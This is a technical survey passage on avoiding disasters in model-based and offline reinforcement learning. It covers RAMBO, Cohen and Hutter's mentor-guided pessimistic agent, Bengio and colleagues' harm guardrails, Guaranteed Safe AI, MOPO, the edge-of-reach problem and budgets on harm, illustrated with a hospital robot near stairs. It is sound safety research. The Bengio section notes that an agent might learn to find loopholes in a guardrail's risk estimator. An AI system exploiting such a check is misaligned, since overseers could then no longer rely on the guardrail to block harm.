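Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid listing the models in advance. Their method, RAMBO, is an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the dynamics model itself to make the policy fail. Its set contains every model T that satisfies

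average over the dataset of TV(T_fit, T)² ≤ ξ,

where T_fit is the model that best fits the data and TV is total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two models give to any event. The average covers only recorded states and actions, so the opponent is free to predict anything elsewhere.

The opponent can also change some predictions in situations the data covers. Only 100 of the hospital robot's 100,000 transitions were near the top step, so a model that predicts a certain fall in all of them raises the average error by at most 0.001. Ordinary training misses hazards near the step because those transitions have so little weight, and the opponent can add false hazards there for the same reason.

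RAMBO builds on an earlier theoretical result, which assumes that the true dynamics are among the models under consideration. With high probability, a policy's value in the worst model of the set is then no higher than its real value. The policy that solves the max-min problem is also nearly as good as any policy whose states and actions the data cover well.

The practical algorithm first fits an ensemble to the data and then repeats these steps:

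1. Simulate short rollouts of the current policy, two or five steps long, from recorded states.
2. Update the policy and its value function on a mixture of real and simulated data, to raise the return.
3. Update the model to reduce λV − (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions), where V is the policy's value in the model.

The third step makes a next state more likely if it is worse than the value function predicted. The weight λ on this adversarial update is small, 0.0003 in most runs, so the update dominates only where there are no data. RAMBO needs no estimate of uncertainty, which is an advantage when ensemble members share a mistake, because the update can move all of them towards a bad outcome that none originally predicted.

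RAMBO does not have the full guarantee. It replaces the limit ξ with a fixed weight and searches by small gradient steps, so it may never find the worst model. It also uses the learned value function to identify bad outcomes. If that function rates a fall too highly, RAMBO, like 1R2R, can steer simulated robots away from the fall.

The benchmark results are uneven. The table shows total normalised scores over 12 datasets from simulated walking, running and hopping robots, and over six datasets in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze.

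| Method | Moving robots | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO, settings chosen by testing | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen offline | 785.5 | 37.8 |
| RAMBO without the opponent | 694.4 | 45.8 |
| COMBO (model-based) | 769.7 | 137.6 |
| CQL (no dynamics model) | 767.4 | 303.6 |

On the moving robots, the opponent added 132 points, and RAMBO had the highest total of the methods compared. It did less well on datasets that include expert behaviour, and on some datasets it did best with λ set to zero. In the mazes, IQL, another method without a dynamics model, scored 378.0. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may be too aggressive there and run into walls. If so, the opponent did not introduce the hazard that mattered. All these scores are average returns, so they give little direct evidence about rare disasters.

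### Traffic that attacks the planner

Much of a self-driving car's uncertainty is about what other drivers will do. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) turns a learned traffic model into an opponent. The planner and the traffic model build movements from the same vocabulary of short motions, so one network can generate both normal and hostile driving. A label on each simulated vehicle determines which kind the network generates.

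Nie and colleagues train in two stages. They first train the traffic model to attack a fixed planner, using only one or two vehicles in a scene. They measure an attacker's contribution by switching that vehicle back to normal driving and checking how much better the planner does. They then freeze the traffic model and train the planner against it, with extra weight on the worst cases and a limit on how far the planner may drift from its original behaviour.

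The planner's loss is based on regret. It compares the new planner with the original one under the same attack, so a collision that neither could avoid adds nothing to the loss. This addresses the problem in the last row of the stairs table, where a powerful enough opponent makes every action equally bad. Nie and colleagues report competitive performance on the nuPlan and InterPlan benchmarks, both in normal traffic and in rare, highly interactive scenes.

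The method limits this opponent with a cap on the number of attackers and a learned vocabulary of motions, not with a statistical test against data. These limits keep the attacks plausible, but the method offers no assurance about hazards outside the vocabulary, such as a load falling from a lorry.

### Respecting precedent

Some AI safety researchers have tried to show in general that an agent that plans for the worst case will avoid disasters nobody thought to specify. Cohen and Hutter define an idealised agent that starts with a countable set of world models and a prior probability for each. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. It then selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models.

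Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, for example a human, who can act in its place. The agent defers to the mentor when a randomly drawn pair of plausible models, one of the world and one of the mentor, predicts that the mentor would do much better. It also defers when the worst-case return of every available policy is zero.

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. With probability at least

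1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E),

the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might. Here μ is the true environment, and μ_E is a twin that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The prior probability of the twin is w(μ_E).

The proof relies on the fact that, until E happens, every observation supports the truth and its twin μ_E equally. With β close enough to 1, μ_E is therefore very likely to stay in the set. Causing E is worthless in μ_E, so the agent picks something else or asks the mentor. This guards against hazards that left no trace in the data, which reweighting a single learned model cannot do.

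The protection requires extreme caution. If the twin has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the failure probability below 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that starting with a period of mentor-led actions could greatly increase the effective prior on the truth, although the ratio between the truth and its twin would not change. The argument also applies to harmless novelties, so a hospital robot of this kind would treat a newly opened corridor much as it treats the stairs until the mentor had used it.

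Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite this caution, the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes, and they note that traps in general environments make the usual finite-time guarantees impossible.

The true environment must be in the agent's set of world models, and the set must be rich enough to contain the twins. Cohen and Hutter argue that the first requirement is harmless if the set includes every world model a computer could approximate. But no computer could plan with a set that large. They accept this and hope that practical approximations will keep some of the agent's properties.

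### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to a separate guardrail, which blocks an action if its risk of harm is too high. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is right. If the correct member is outvoted, the average opinion can badly understate the danger, but the highest estimate on the committee can't be lower than the correct member's.

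Their first bound assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm the theory predicts, then picks the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the chosen theory's predicted probability of harm is at least the true probability, but the theorem does not bound how much data this takes.

The second bound allows the data to change as the agent acts. The guardrail ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is not the CVaR level.) If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk predicted by any theory in this set is never below the true risk. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05,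 this condition requires α to be below about 0.00005.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. Over 10,000 games, the set's size had the same effect as in the stairs example. With α near 1, the set contained few theories, so the guardrail rarely blocked anything and many agents died. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

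With a looser setting (a large α), the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true harm probability was 0.5. A summary statistic could hide this, because over all actions combined the guardrail often overestimated risk, as a cautious method should. Those overestimates came mostly from safer actions, so the guardrail both raised false alarms and missed hazards.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its threshold was a 10% risk per action. Taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion. A guarantee for each action therefore does little to limit the risk over a long deployment unless the threshold is very low.

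Both bounds require the truth to have a nonzero prior probability. If its prior probability is zero and the observations are independent, the posterior probability concentrates instead on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of overall fit. These theories can still be badly wrong about rare harms. For example, the best-fitting normal distribution gave the 1-metre drop almost no probability.

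Bengio and colleagues list overcaution, the amount of computation the probabilities require, and errors in the learned estimates as open problems. They suggest a mentor to address overcaution and neural networks trained to approximate the probabilities to reduce computation. They offer no comparable solution for errors in the learned estimates. An agent might learn to find loopholes in the guardrail's risk estimator, which would be a form of model exploitation.

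### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader programme with three components. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. The verifier may produce a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification itself can include probabilities, in reply to the charge that advocates expect failure rates of zero.

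The guarantee is always relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a model that covers every relevant effect and is conservative where possible. They rank ways of obtaining one from level 0, with no explicit model, to level 5, which requires safety in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator, the kind of model that RAMBO and Dreamer use, is at level 1. At level 3, human experts audit models of cause and effect.

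A calculation in the proposal shows how model error weakens a proof of safety. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, that is 95% over 50 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The bound ε must hold for the states that the chosen policy visits. A planner that favours plans whose value the model overestimates could make ε much larger than an ordinary test suggests.

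Critics object that the world is too complex for any model to support such guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, but a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker, since an AI system could have an accurate model that people cannot audit or verify.

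Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, defends it in more detail in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model has to be *sound*, meaning that whatever it implies is true, but it doesn't have to be exact. It might imply that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. A monitor can compare the model with incoming observations and hand control to a simpler backup system if the observations contradict the model.

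Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, replied that it is "risible" to claim that sound models can be both feasible and informative. He also argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second objection misses part of Ammann's case, because the proof assumes the model is sound and the monitor tests that assumption. But a monitor can only react to a discrepancy it can detect, and if a robot is on the top step, the first detectable discrepancy may be its fall.

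The first objection is harder to answer because it raises the problem of the set's size again. A model that allows for everything is sound but rules out every action. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, where engineers can state tight limits with confidence. She considers it unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. A hospital corridor contains both kinds of problem, since engineers can measure a robot's braking distance but cannot put a tight limit on where a visitor will step next.

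## Penalising or cutting short uncertain rollouts

A planner can guard against model errors by subtracting an *uncertainty penalty* from the predicted reward wherever the fitted model seems unreliable, or by ending the rollout there. Neither approach requires searching for the worst plausible model. Many offline reinforcement learning methods use one or the other, often using ensemble disagreement to measure unreliability.

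Uncertainty penalties can stop a policy from exploiting errors in its model, but on the standard benchmarks much of their benefit seems to come from correcting a fault in the value function instead. The states where a model is uncertain are also often not the ones where the robot is in danger.

### From one-step errors to a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derived the penalty by comparing a policy's return in the real environment, J(π), with its return in the model, Ĵ(π). Imagine a run in which the model generates the first j transitions and the real environment generates all the rest, and let W_j be its expected return. Then W₀ is J(π), and W_j approaches Ĵ(π) as j grows. The gap between the two returns is therefore a sum of small changes:

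Ĵ(π) − J(π) = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

Each change replaces one real transition with a simulated one. Its effect depends only on how much that replacement alters the value of the next state,

G(s, a) = E[V(s′)] under the model − E[V(s′)] under the real dynamics,

where V(s′) is the return that the policy would really earn from s′ onwards. With discount factor γ, the whole gap is

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σ over t of γ^(t+1) · E[G(s_t, a_t)].

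The states and actions in this sum come from rollouts in the model, so generating them doesn't require knowing which states the policy would reach in the real environment.

The planner still can't compute G, because it knows neither V nor the real dynamics, but it can bound G. If every reward lies between 0 and r_max, then V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). G is at most that range multiplied by the total variation distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones. Suppose a function u(s, a) is never smaller than this distance. Then

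J(π) ≥ the expected discounted sum of r(s, a) − λu(s, a) in the model, with λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ).

A policy trained in the model on the penalised reward r − λu will therefore earn at least as much in reality as its penalised return in the model. Yu and colleagues also prove that the trained policy is at most 2λε(π) worse than any other policy π, where ε(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along π's rollouts. If the model is accurate along the routes in the data, the robot should do at least about as well as whoever drove them.

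For rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 0.99/0.01 = 99. If the model's probabilities are wrong by 0.01 at every step, the penalty is 0.99 per step. A policy that earns the full reward of 1 at every step then has a return of 100 in the model but a penalised return of 1, which makes the guarantee nearly useless even though it still holds.

The penalty is this large because the proof assumes that any misplaced probability could turn the best possible future into the worst. That assumption is reasonable when an error could mean a fall down the stairs, but not for a small position error in an empty corridor. Yu and colleagues give a milder version for values that change gradually with the state. If moving the next state by one unit changes its value by at most L, then λ = γL, and for deterministic dynamics u only needs to bound the distance between the predicted and real next states. They note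 that L is generally impossible to verify from a fixed dataset. L would also be very large at the top of the stairs, where a small change in position could cause a fall.

### What remains when u is only an estimate

In the algorithm that Yu and colleagues tested, u is the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts, rather than a proven bound. They say this choice "lacks theoretical guarantees". On the standard benchmark datasets, they set λ between 0.5 and 5 and used rollouts of one or five steps. These values of λ are not directly comparable with 99, because a standard deviation is not a distance between probabilities. Yu and colleagues chose them by trying several settings and keeping the ones whose policies scored best, not by using the formula. Lu and colleagues describe the same gap between theory and practice across existing methods.

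If u only estimates the model's true error d(s, a), as ensemble disagreement does, the derivation still gives a weaker bound. The real return is at least the penalised return minus λ times the expected discounted sum of max(0, d − u), the amount by which u underestimates the error. Where all the models make the same mistake, u is zero and the penalty leaves out the whole error. The planner cannot calculate how much error the penalty leaves out.

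The three-route example shows the difference. Each trip counts as a single prediction. Costs run from 10 to 1,000, so an error of d in the probabilities can change the average cost by at most 990d. The model's error is 0.02 on Route A, where it wrongly predicts a crash, and 0.04 on Route B, where it misses a real one. Suppose the ensemble's disagreement equals the error on A, but all its models miss the crash on B.

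| Route | Predicted mean | Penalised by true error | Penalised by disagreement | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false alarm) | 29.8 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 10 |
| B (missed hazard) | 30 | 69.6 | 30 | 68.8 |
| C (modelled correctly) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

When the penalty is the true error, no route scores below its true cost, and the planner chooses A, the best route. It chooses B, the worst, when the penalty is disagreement instead. Any penalty on A above 0.2 causes this mistake.

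Even the exact penalty only prevents the planner from underestimating the average. Under Pariente and Indelman's bound, covering CVaR at α = 0.05 requires a penalty 20 times as large. Route B's penalty would rise from 39.6 to 792, which raises its predicted CVaR from 30 to 822, just above the true value of 806. Route A's score would rise to 802, and the planner would choose Route C.

Yu and colleagues found that a penalty matters most when a policy has to go beyond its training data. They used recordings of a half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant" running forwards, but changed the rewards so that the half-cheetah had to jump while running and the ant had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The table compares average returns on these tasks with those on an ordinary half-cheetah dataset.

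| Penalty | Half-cheetah, ordinary task | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | 3,819 | – |

On the ordinary task, the penalty barely changed the average return but made the training runs more consistent. On the new tasks, most of the return depended on the penalty. The policies also had limited ability to go beyond the data. When the ant had to run at 60 degrees, it earned 841 on average, less than half the return of the best recorded trajectory.

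### Bad states, shortened rollouts and curiosity

MOReL (Kidambi et al.), published in the same year as MOPO, uses a threshold on ensemble disagreement instead of a gradual penalty. A rollout that exceeds the threshold moves to an artificial low-reward state that it can never leave. Another option is to truncate the rollout at the threshold and use the value function to estimate the rewards that would have followed.

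Suppose a 50-step trip earns an undiscounted reward of 1 per step. The 21st step is unfamiliar, but it and the 29 steps after it are harmless.

| Treatment of the unfamiliar step | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Penalty of 5 | 45 |
| Bad state with no further reward | 20 |
| Truncation, remaining value estimated correctly at 30 | 50 |
| Truncation, remaining value estimated at 60 | 80 |

Yu and colleagues argue for the gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. This helps in a harmless stretch of corridor, where the robot would lose 30 points of predicted reward under MOReL's rule. Next to a staircase, a single risky action may make the robot fall. If the best alternative scores 40, MOReL's bad state will stop the robot from trying the unfamiliar step, but a penalty of 5 will not.

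Truncating a rollout stops model errors from accumulating but makes its score depend on the value function, which can be just as wrong, so truncation is not pessimistic in itself.

All of these methods keep a policy away from unfamiliar places, so they also preserve false alarms. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, address this by changing the sign of the penalty. At each step, their planner draws several candidate actions from the current policy and simulates each one for a few steps. It then picks the action with the highest value of

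total predicted reward + α · total ensemble disagreement.

α is negative when the planner generates simulated data for training the policy, which keeps the rollouts where the models agree. It is positive when the planner chooses actions in the real environment, so the robot gathers data where the models disagree. The policy trains only on the ordinary reward, with no bonus for disagreement. Adding COPlanner to existing methods nearly doubled the speed at which they learned from real data. It also raised final performance by about 10% to 33% on three groups of simulated control tasks.

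COPlanner needs further trials in the environment, so it can't help with a fixed dataset. It explores places that are both uncertain and promising, because it treats many low-reward experiences, such as the different ways a robot can fall, as not very useful for improving the policy. This is a problem for rare disasters, since a model needs experience of falls to predict them. The exploration also happens on the real robot, so if an uncertain, promising place is a shortcut past the stairs, the robot will try it.

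### Perfect models that make planners fail

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether penalties work by limiting model errors. They replaced the learned dynamics model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. The simulator has no errors, so every uncertainty penalty becomes zero and all the penalty methods become the same algorithm. If model errors had been the main problem, the scores should have risen.

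The table shows scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The results with a learned model come from MOBILE, one of the strongest penalty methods at the time. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as the alternative.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Penalty methods, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
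| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The scores fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets tested, but hardly changed on two of the half-cheetah datasets. Model errors cannot explain the failures that did occur.

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the short rollouts. Each simulated transition updates the value function Q by the rule

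Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)).

The update changes the estimate at s and relies on the estimate at s′. If rollouts last k steps, a state that is reachable only at the last step appears in the training data as s′ but never as s. The updates use its estimated value but never correct it, so the estimate can be anything. The policy is trained to seek high values, so it moves towards the *edge-of-reach* states, as these are called, with the most inflated estimates. The updates then spread the error to earlier states, and the estimates grow without limit.

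The same thing could happen to the hospital robot. Suppose its rollouts last five steps and start from recorded positions in the corridor, and the bottom of the stairs is exactly five steps from the nearest recorded position. A rollout can end at the bottom but can never continue from there, so if the value function overestimates the value of being there, as it might in 1R2R, nothing corrects it. The policy will then learn to drive down the stairs, even though the dynamics model predicts the fall perfectly.

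Two pieces of evidence support this diagnosis. In a failing run on the walker, the estimated values grew so large that only rewards of about 100 million per step could have justified them, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues also built a small two-dimensional task with known dynamics, where training failed in the same way. They fixed it by supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states encountered in training.

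Penalties help with this problem by accident. Ensemble disagreement tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalising it makes those states less attractive. The true model error also tends to grow with distance from the data, so the earlier experiment in which Yu and colleagues used it as a penalty can't separate the two explanations. The same problem may explain why the value function of 1R2R, which also trains on short rollouts, sometimes diverged without risk aversion.

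RAVL corrects the values directly. It trains several value functions and uses their lowest estimate at the next state, s′, in each update. The estimates differ most at states they were never trained on, so the minimum is low there. With a learned model, RAVL roughly matched the best penalty methods without penalising uncertainty in the dynamics. But it is still pessimistic and relies on disagreement between the value functions, so it would fail if they all overestimated the same untrained state.

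Sims and colleagues point out that dynamics models for these benchmarks are already highly accurate, so their experiment tests penalties with a good model. Models of rare disasters are usually poor, and a planner using one may need protection from both kinds of error.

### Long rollouts and no penalty

If the damage comes from the value estimate at the end of a rollout, a longer rollout should reduce it, because discounting shrinks that estimate's influence. Suppose the final state is overrated by 100. With γ = 0.99, this adds 95 to the estimated value of the first state in a five-step rollout, 53 in a 64-step rollout, and 0.6 in a 512-step rollout.

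*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEUBAY, an algorithm built on this idea. NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty and maximises the average return over an ensemble of plausible models.

The NEUBAY paper argues against pessimism using a two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers. Lever 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The dataset contains only pulls of lever 0, so the ensemble's uncertainty about lever 1 is about ten times as large as its uncertainty about lever 0. A planner with a strong enough uncertainty penalty will always pull lever 0. NEUBAY's policy has a memory, so it can try lever 1 for a while and then settle on whichever lever gives more reward.

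As a simplified example, suppose the policy has 100 pulls, spends ten of them on lever 1 and then always identifies the better lever. If lever 1 pays with probability 0.9, the policy earns 90 on average, while the pessimistic planner earns 50. If lever 1 pays with probability 0.1, the policy earns 46. Compared with the pessimistic planner, the policy gains 40 in the first case and loses 4 in the second, so pessimism is a poor choice unless lever 1 is very unlikely to be better.

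The example depends on every mistake losing little reward. If lever 1 were an untried shortcut and a bad result meant a fall that lost the robot 1,000 in reward, ten trials could lose far more than the robot would ever gain. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

On realistic tasks, NEUBAY trains 100 dynamics models and uses only one for each rollout. The policy can then learn to recognise which model fits what it has observed so far. Each rollout continues until the episode ends or ensemble disagreement exceeds a cutoff, which by default is the highest disagreement in the recorded data. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. A normalisation step inside each network keeps the predicted states from growing without limit, which they did after about ten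 steps in one test without it.

Lowering the cutoff made the results much worse, even though a lower cutoff looks more cautious. The table shows the average score on 12 datasets of simulated running, hopping and walking robots.

| Share of recorded data below the cutoff | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |

When scores collapsed, the estimated values far exceeded the returns the policy earned, as the diagnosis by Sims and colleagues predicts. Adding a small uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY left the average almost unchanged at 80.4, and the strongest penalty reduced it to 57.4.

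NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin, but it did not beat the strongest earlier methods overall. The best earlier method averaged 83.6 on the 12 datasets in the table, and on six maze datasets the best model-based method scored 64.9 to NEUBAY's 28.8. NEUBAY did well on data from poor policies and on moderately varied data, but it was among the best methods on only three of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. On one of these narrow datasets, from a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised its score from 54 to 106. As with 1R2R, these scores depend on settings tuned for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment.

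### What average scores leave out

The benchmark results give almost no information about rare disasters. Ni and colleagues scored each of the 12 datasets in the table with 120 episodes, and a disaster that happens in one episode out of 1,000 has an 89% chance of not appearing in any of them. Even if the disaster reduced that episode's return to zero, it would lower a long-run average of 80 by only 0.08.

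The benchmark scores reflect frequent failures. When a hopping or walking robot falls, its episode ends early and it loses the rest of its reward, so a policy that often falls can't score well. This makes the benchmarks useful for detecting collapsed value functions and severe model exploitation.

Average scores can also hide unreliable training. On the medium walker dataset, NEUBAY's record average of 106.4 came with a standard deviation of 23 across training runs, while the previous best method averaged 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Someone who could train and deploy only one policy, and who mainly wanted to avoid bad outcomes, might prefer the older method.

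### Where uncertainty and danger differ

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, counted collisions instead of averaging returns. The test used a simulated robot in an arena 10 metres square, with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot senses its surroundings with 32 lidar beams, which measure distances by laser, and cannot observe how the obstacles will move. At each step, the planner compares 50 action sequences of ten steps and minimises

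distance to the goal + a small cost for effort + λ · risk.

Wang kept the dynamics model and planner fixed and tried four versions of the risk term:

- ensemble disagreement along the rollout;
- a collision predictor, a small network trained on whether past actions had ended in a collision;
- the shortest lidar distance along the rollout;
- the predicted time until an obstacle comes within 40 centimetres.

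Each version faced the same 200 starting layouts. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Weight λ | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Lidar distance | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% | 11% |

Penalising disagreement made collisions more frequent, while the other terms cut them by about half or more. Wang's explanation is that the models disagreed most in open areas with little data, whereas collisions happen at the edges of obstacles. Over about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative, at −0.06, because an obstacle's motion was easy to predict once the robot had observed it. A planner that avoids disagreement may therefore leave an open area for a narrow gap between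 obstacles.

Wang proposes checking any risk signal against recorded outcomes before a planner uses it. The check rejects a signal if its correlation with the outcome is below 0.3 or its AUC is below 0.65. Disagreement fails both tests, with an AUC of 0.60, while the collision predictor passes with 0.97. After deployment, developers should keep comparing the signal with actual outcomes and replace it if it becomes less predictive.

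The check is sensible and easy to run where collisions are common, but rare disasters provide too little data for it. With only ten recorded crashes, an AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the check could not reliably distinguish a useless signal from one that should pass. The collision predictor has the same problem because it has to learn from crashes. A robot that crashes on 4% of trips needs about 750 trips to record 30 crashes, and one that crashes on 1 in 10,000 needs about 300,000.

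The evidence that the penalty did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. Wang reports no significance test for the rise in collision rate from 26% to 34%, and a simple test that ignores the matched layouts gives a p-value of about 0.08. The 26% baseline also matches none of the collision rates, from 12% to 38%, that Wang reports for four types of dynamics model under the same planner. This short workshop paper compares the risk terms in only one simulated, partially observable environment, using an ensemble of only three members.

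The comparison also favours the alternatives. The lidar term is close to the definition of a collision, and the planner computes it from a map of the obstacles' current positions. The collision predictor, as Wang describes it, takes only the robot's state and action as inputs, although the obstacles move to new random positions in every episode. It is unclear how such a network could reach an AUC of 0.97.

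Most importantly, with λ = 0 the planner's score includes no cost for collisions. MOPO subtracts its penalty from a reward that can already include predicted harm, and the penalty is meant to correct that prediction where the model may be too optimistic. In Wang's experiment, disagreement is instead the only sign of danger. The experiment is good evidence that uncertainty cannot replace a measure of harm, but it does not test whether an uncertainty penalty helps a planner that already accounts for harm.

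### A penalty on a real robot

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tested such a combination on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The reward already penalises tilting and knocking the knees against something. Their dynamics model has five prediction heads on one shared network, the arrangement whose limits Singh pointed out. The uncertainty penalty is λ times the variance of the heads' predictions.

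The robot's ability to walk depended on the penalty weight, λ. At λ = 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the model but failed outside it, with collisions or no walking. At λ = 2 or more, the robot stood still or barely moved. A value of 1 worked well. The usable values therefore spanned less than a factor of four, and Li and colleagues warn that the right weight may differ from task to task.

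They then trained a policy on about one hour of recordings from the real robot, without a physics simulator, and ran it on the hardware. An ETH Zurich project page reports that a revised version of the system performed about as well on real robots as strong methods that learn by trial and error. With a modest amount of real data added, it did better than policies trained by trial and error in a simulator.

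These results show that a penalty can be part of a working controller, but Li and colleagues present the hardware test as a video and give no failure rate. They also report that the penalty was not enough for fully stable training on real data alone. The real data lacked labels for when the feet and knees touched the ground, and simulated data with these labels made training more stable.

The recordings also help explain why the penalty worked here and not in Wang's arena. During the hour of data collection, an expert policy controlled the robot, which never fell or hit anything. The data therefore contained no falls, so a penalty that kept the new policy close to the data also kept it away from falls. In Wang's arena, obstacles were everywhere, so staying close to familiar situations did not mean avoiding them.

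The hospital robot faces both situations. Its drivers have mostly avoided the top step, so there is little data there and a penalty will tend to steer the robot away. But the robot passes doorways on every trip, so its models may make similar predictions about what usually happens there, including how often someone steps out. A penalty on their disagreement would then barely slow the robot where it is most likely to hit a visitor.

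## Keeping a safety limit when the model predicts the harm

When an uncertainty penalty gives too little protection, as in the hospital's doorways, the planner can limit the predicted harm directly. A policy can learn to respect the limit during training, or a safety filter can enforce it at run time by replacing dangerous actions. Both methods need dynamics models that predict the harm, such as collisions, reasonably well.

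### A budget for harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The planner looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b,

where J is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost, and b is a budget that people set in advance. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, describe a common choice of cost, which is 1 for each step in a harmful state and 0 otherwise. J_c is then the expected number of harmful steps. The probability of any harm in a run can't be higher than that number, so a budget of 0.01 also limits the probability to 1%.

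Many methods enforce the budget through an adjustable price λ. They train the policy to maximise J − λ·J_c and keep updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + μ · (J_c(π) − b)),

where μ sets the size of each change. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. In Wang's arena the weight on risk stayed fixed, so the collision rate was whatever that weight happened to produce.

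A budget on expected harm can still allow rare, severe harm. Suppose the hospital allows an average of 10 minutes of damage per trip. A robot that scuffs the wall on every trip, doing 10 minutes of damage each time, uses the whole budget. So does a robot that does no damage on 99% of trips but crashes on the other 1%, doing 1,000 minutes of damage each time. At 50 trips a day, the second robot would crash about every two days. The CVaR at α = 0.05 is 10 minutes for the first robot and 200 for the second, so a limit on CVaR would distinguish them. It would also magnify errors in the predicted crash rate, as CVaR does when used in a score.

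### How the planner uses up the budget

If riskier behaviour earns more reward, the planner will choose riskier plans until the predicted harm reaches the limit. If the model then underestimates the harm at all, the actual harm will exceed the limit.

Suppose driving at speed v saves 10v minutes and causes expected damage of v² minutes, but the model predicts damage of only k·v². One planner maximises the time saved minus the predicted damage. Another maximises the time saved while keeping the predicted damage within a budget of 25 minutes. With a perfect model (k = 1), both choose v = 5.

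| Model's k | Weighted score lost | Damage above the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 25% |

The weighted score is almost flat near its maximum, so driving slightly too fast lowers it only a little. As the model's error shrinks, this loss falls with the square of the error, while the excess over the budget falls only in proportion to it.

Choosing among many plans makes this worse. Suppose 50 fast plans each have a true expected cost of 12, the budget is 10, and the model's cost estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. About eight will appear to be within the budget. If fast plans have higher reward than safe ones, the planner will choose one of those eight. This is another form of the winner's curse, in which a favourable error lets a plan pass the safety check.

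### CAP: adjusting the margin by the real cost

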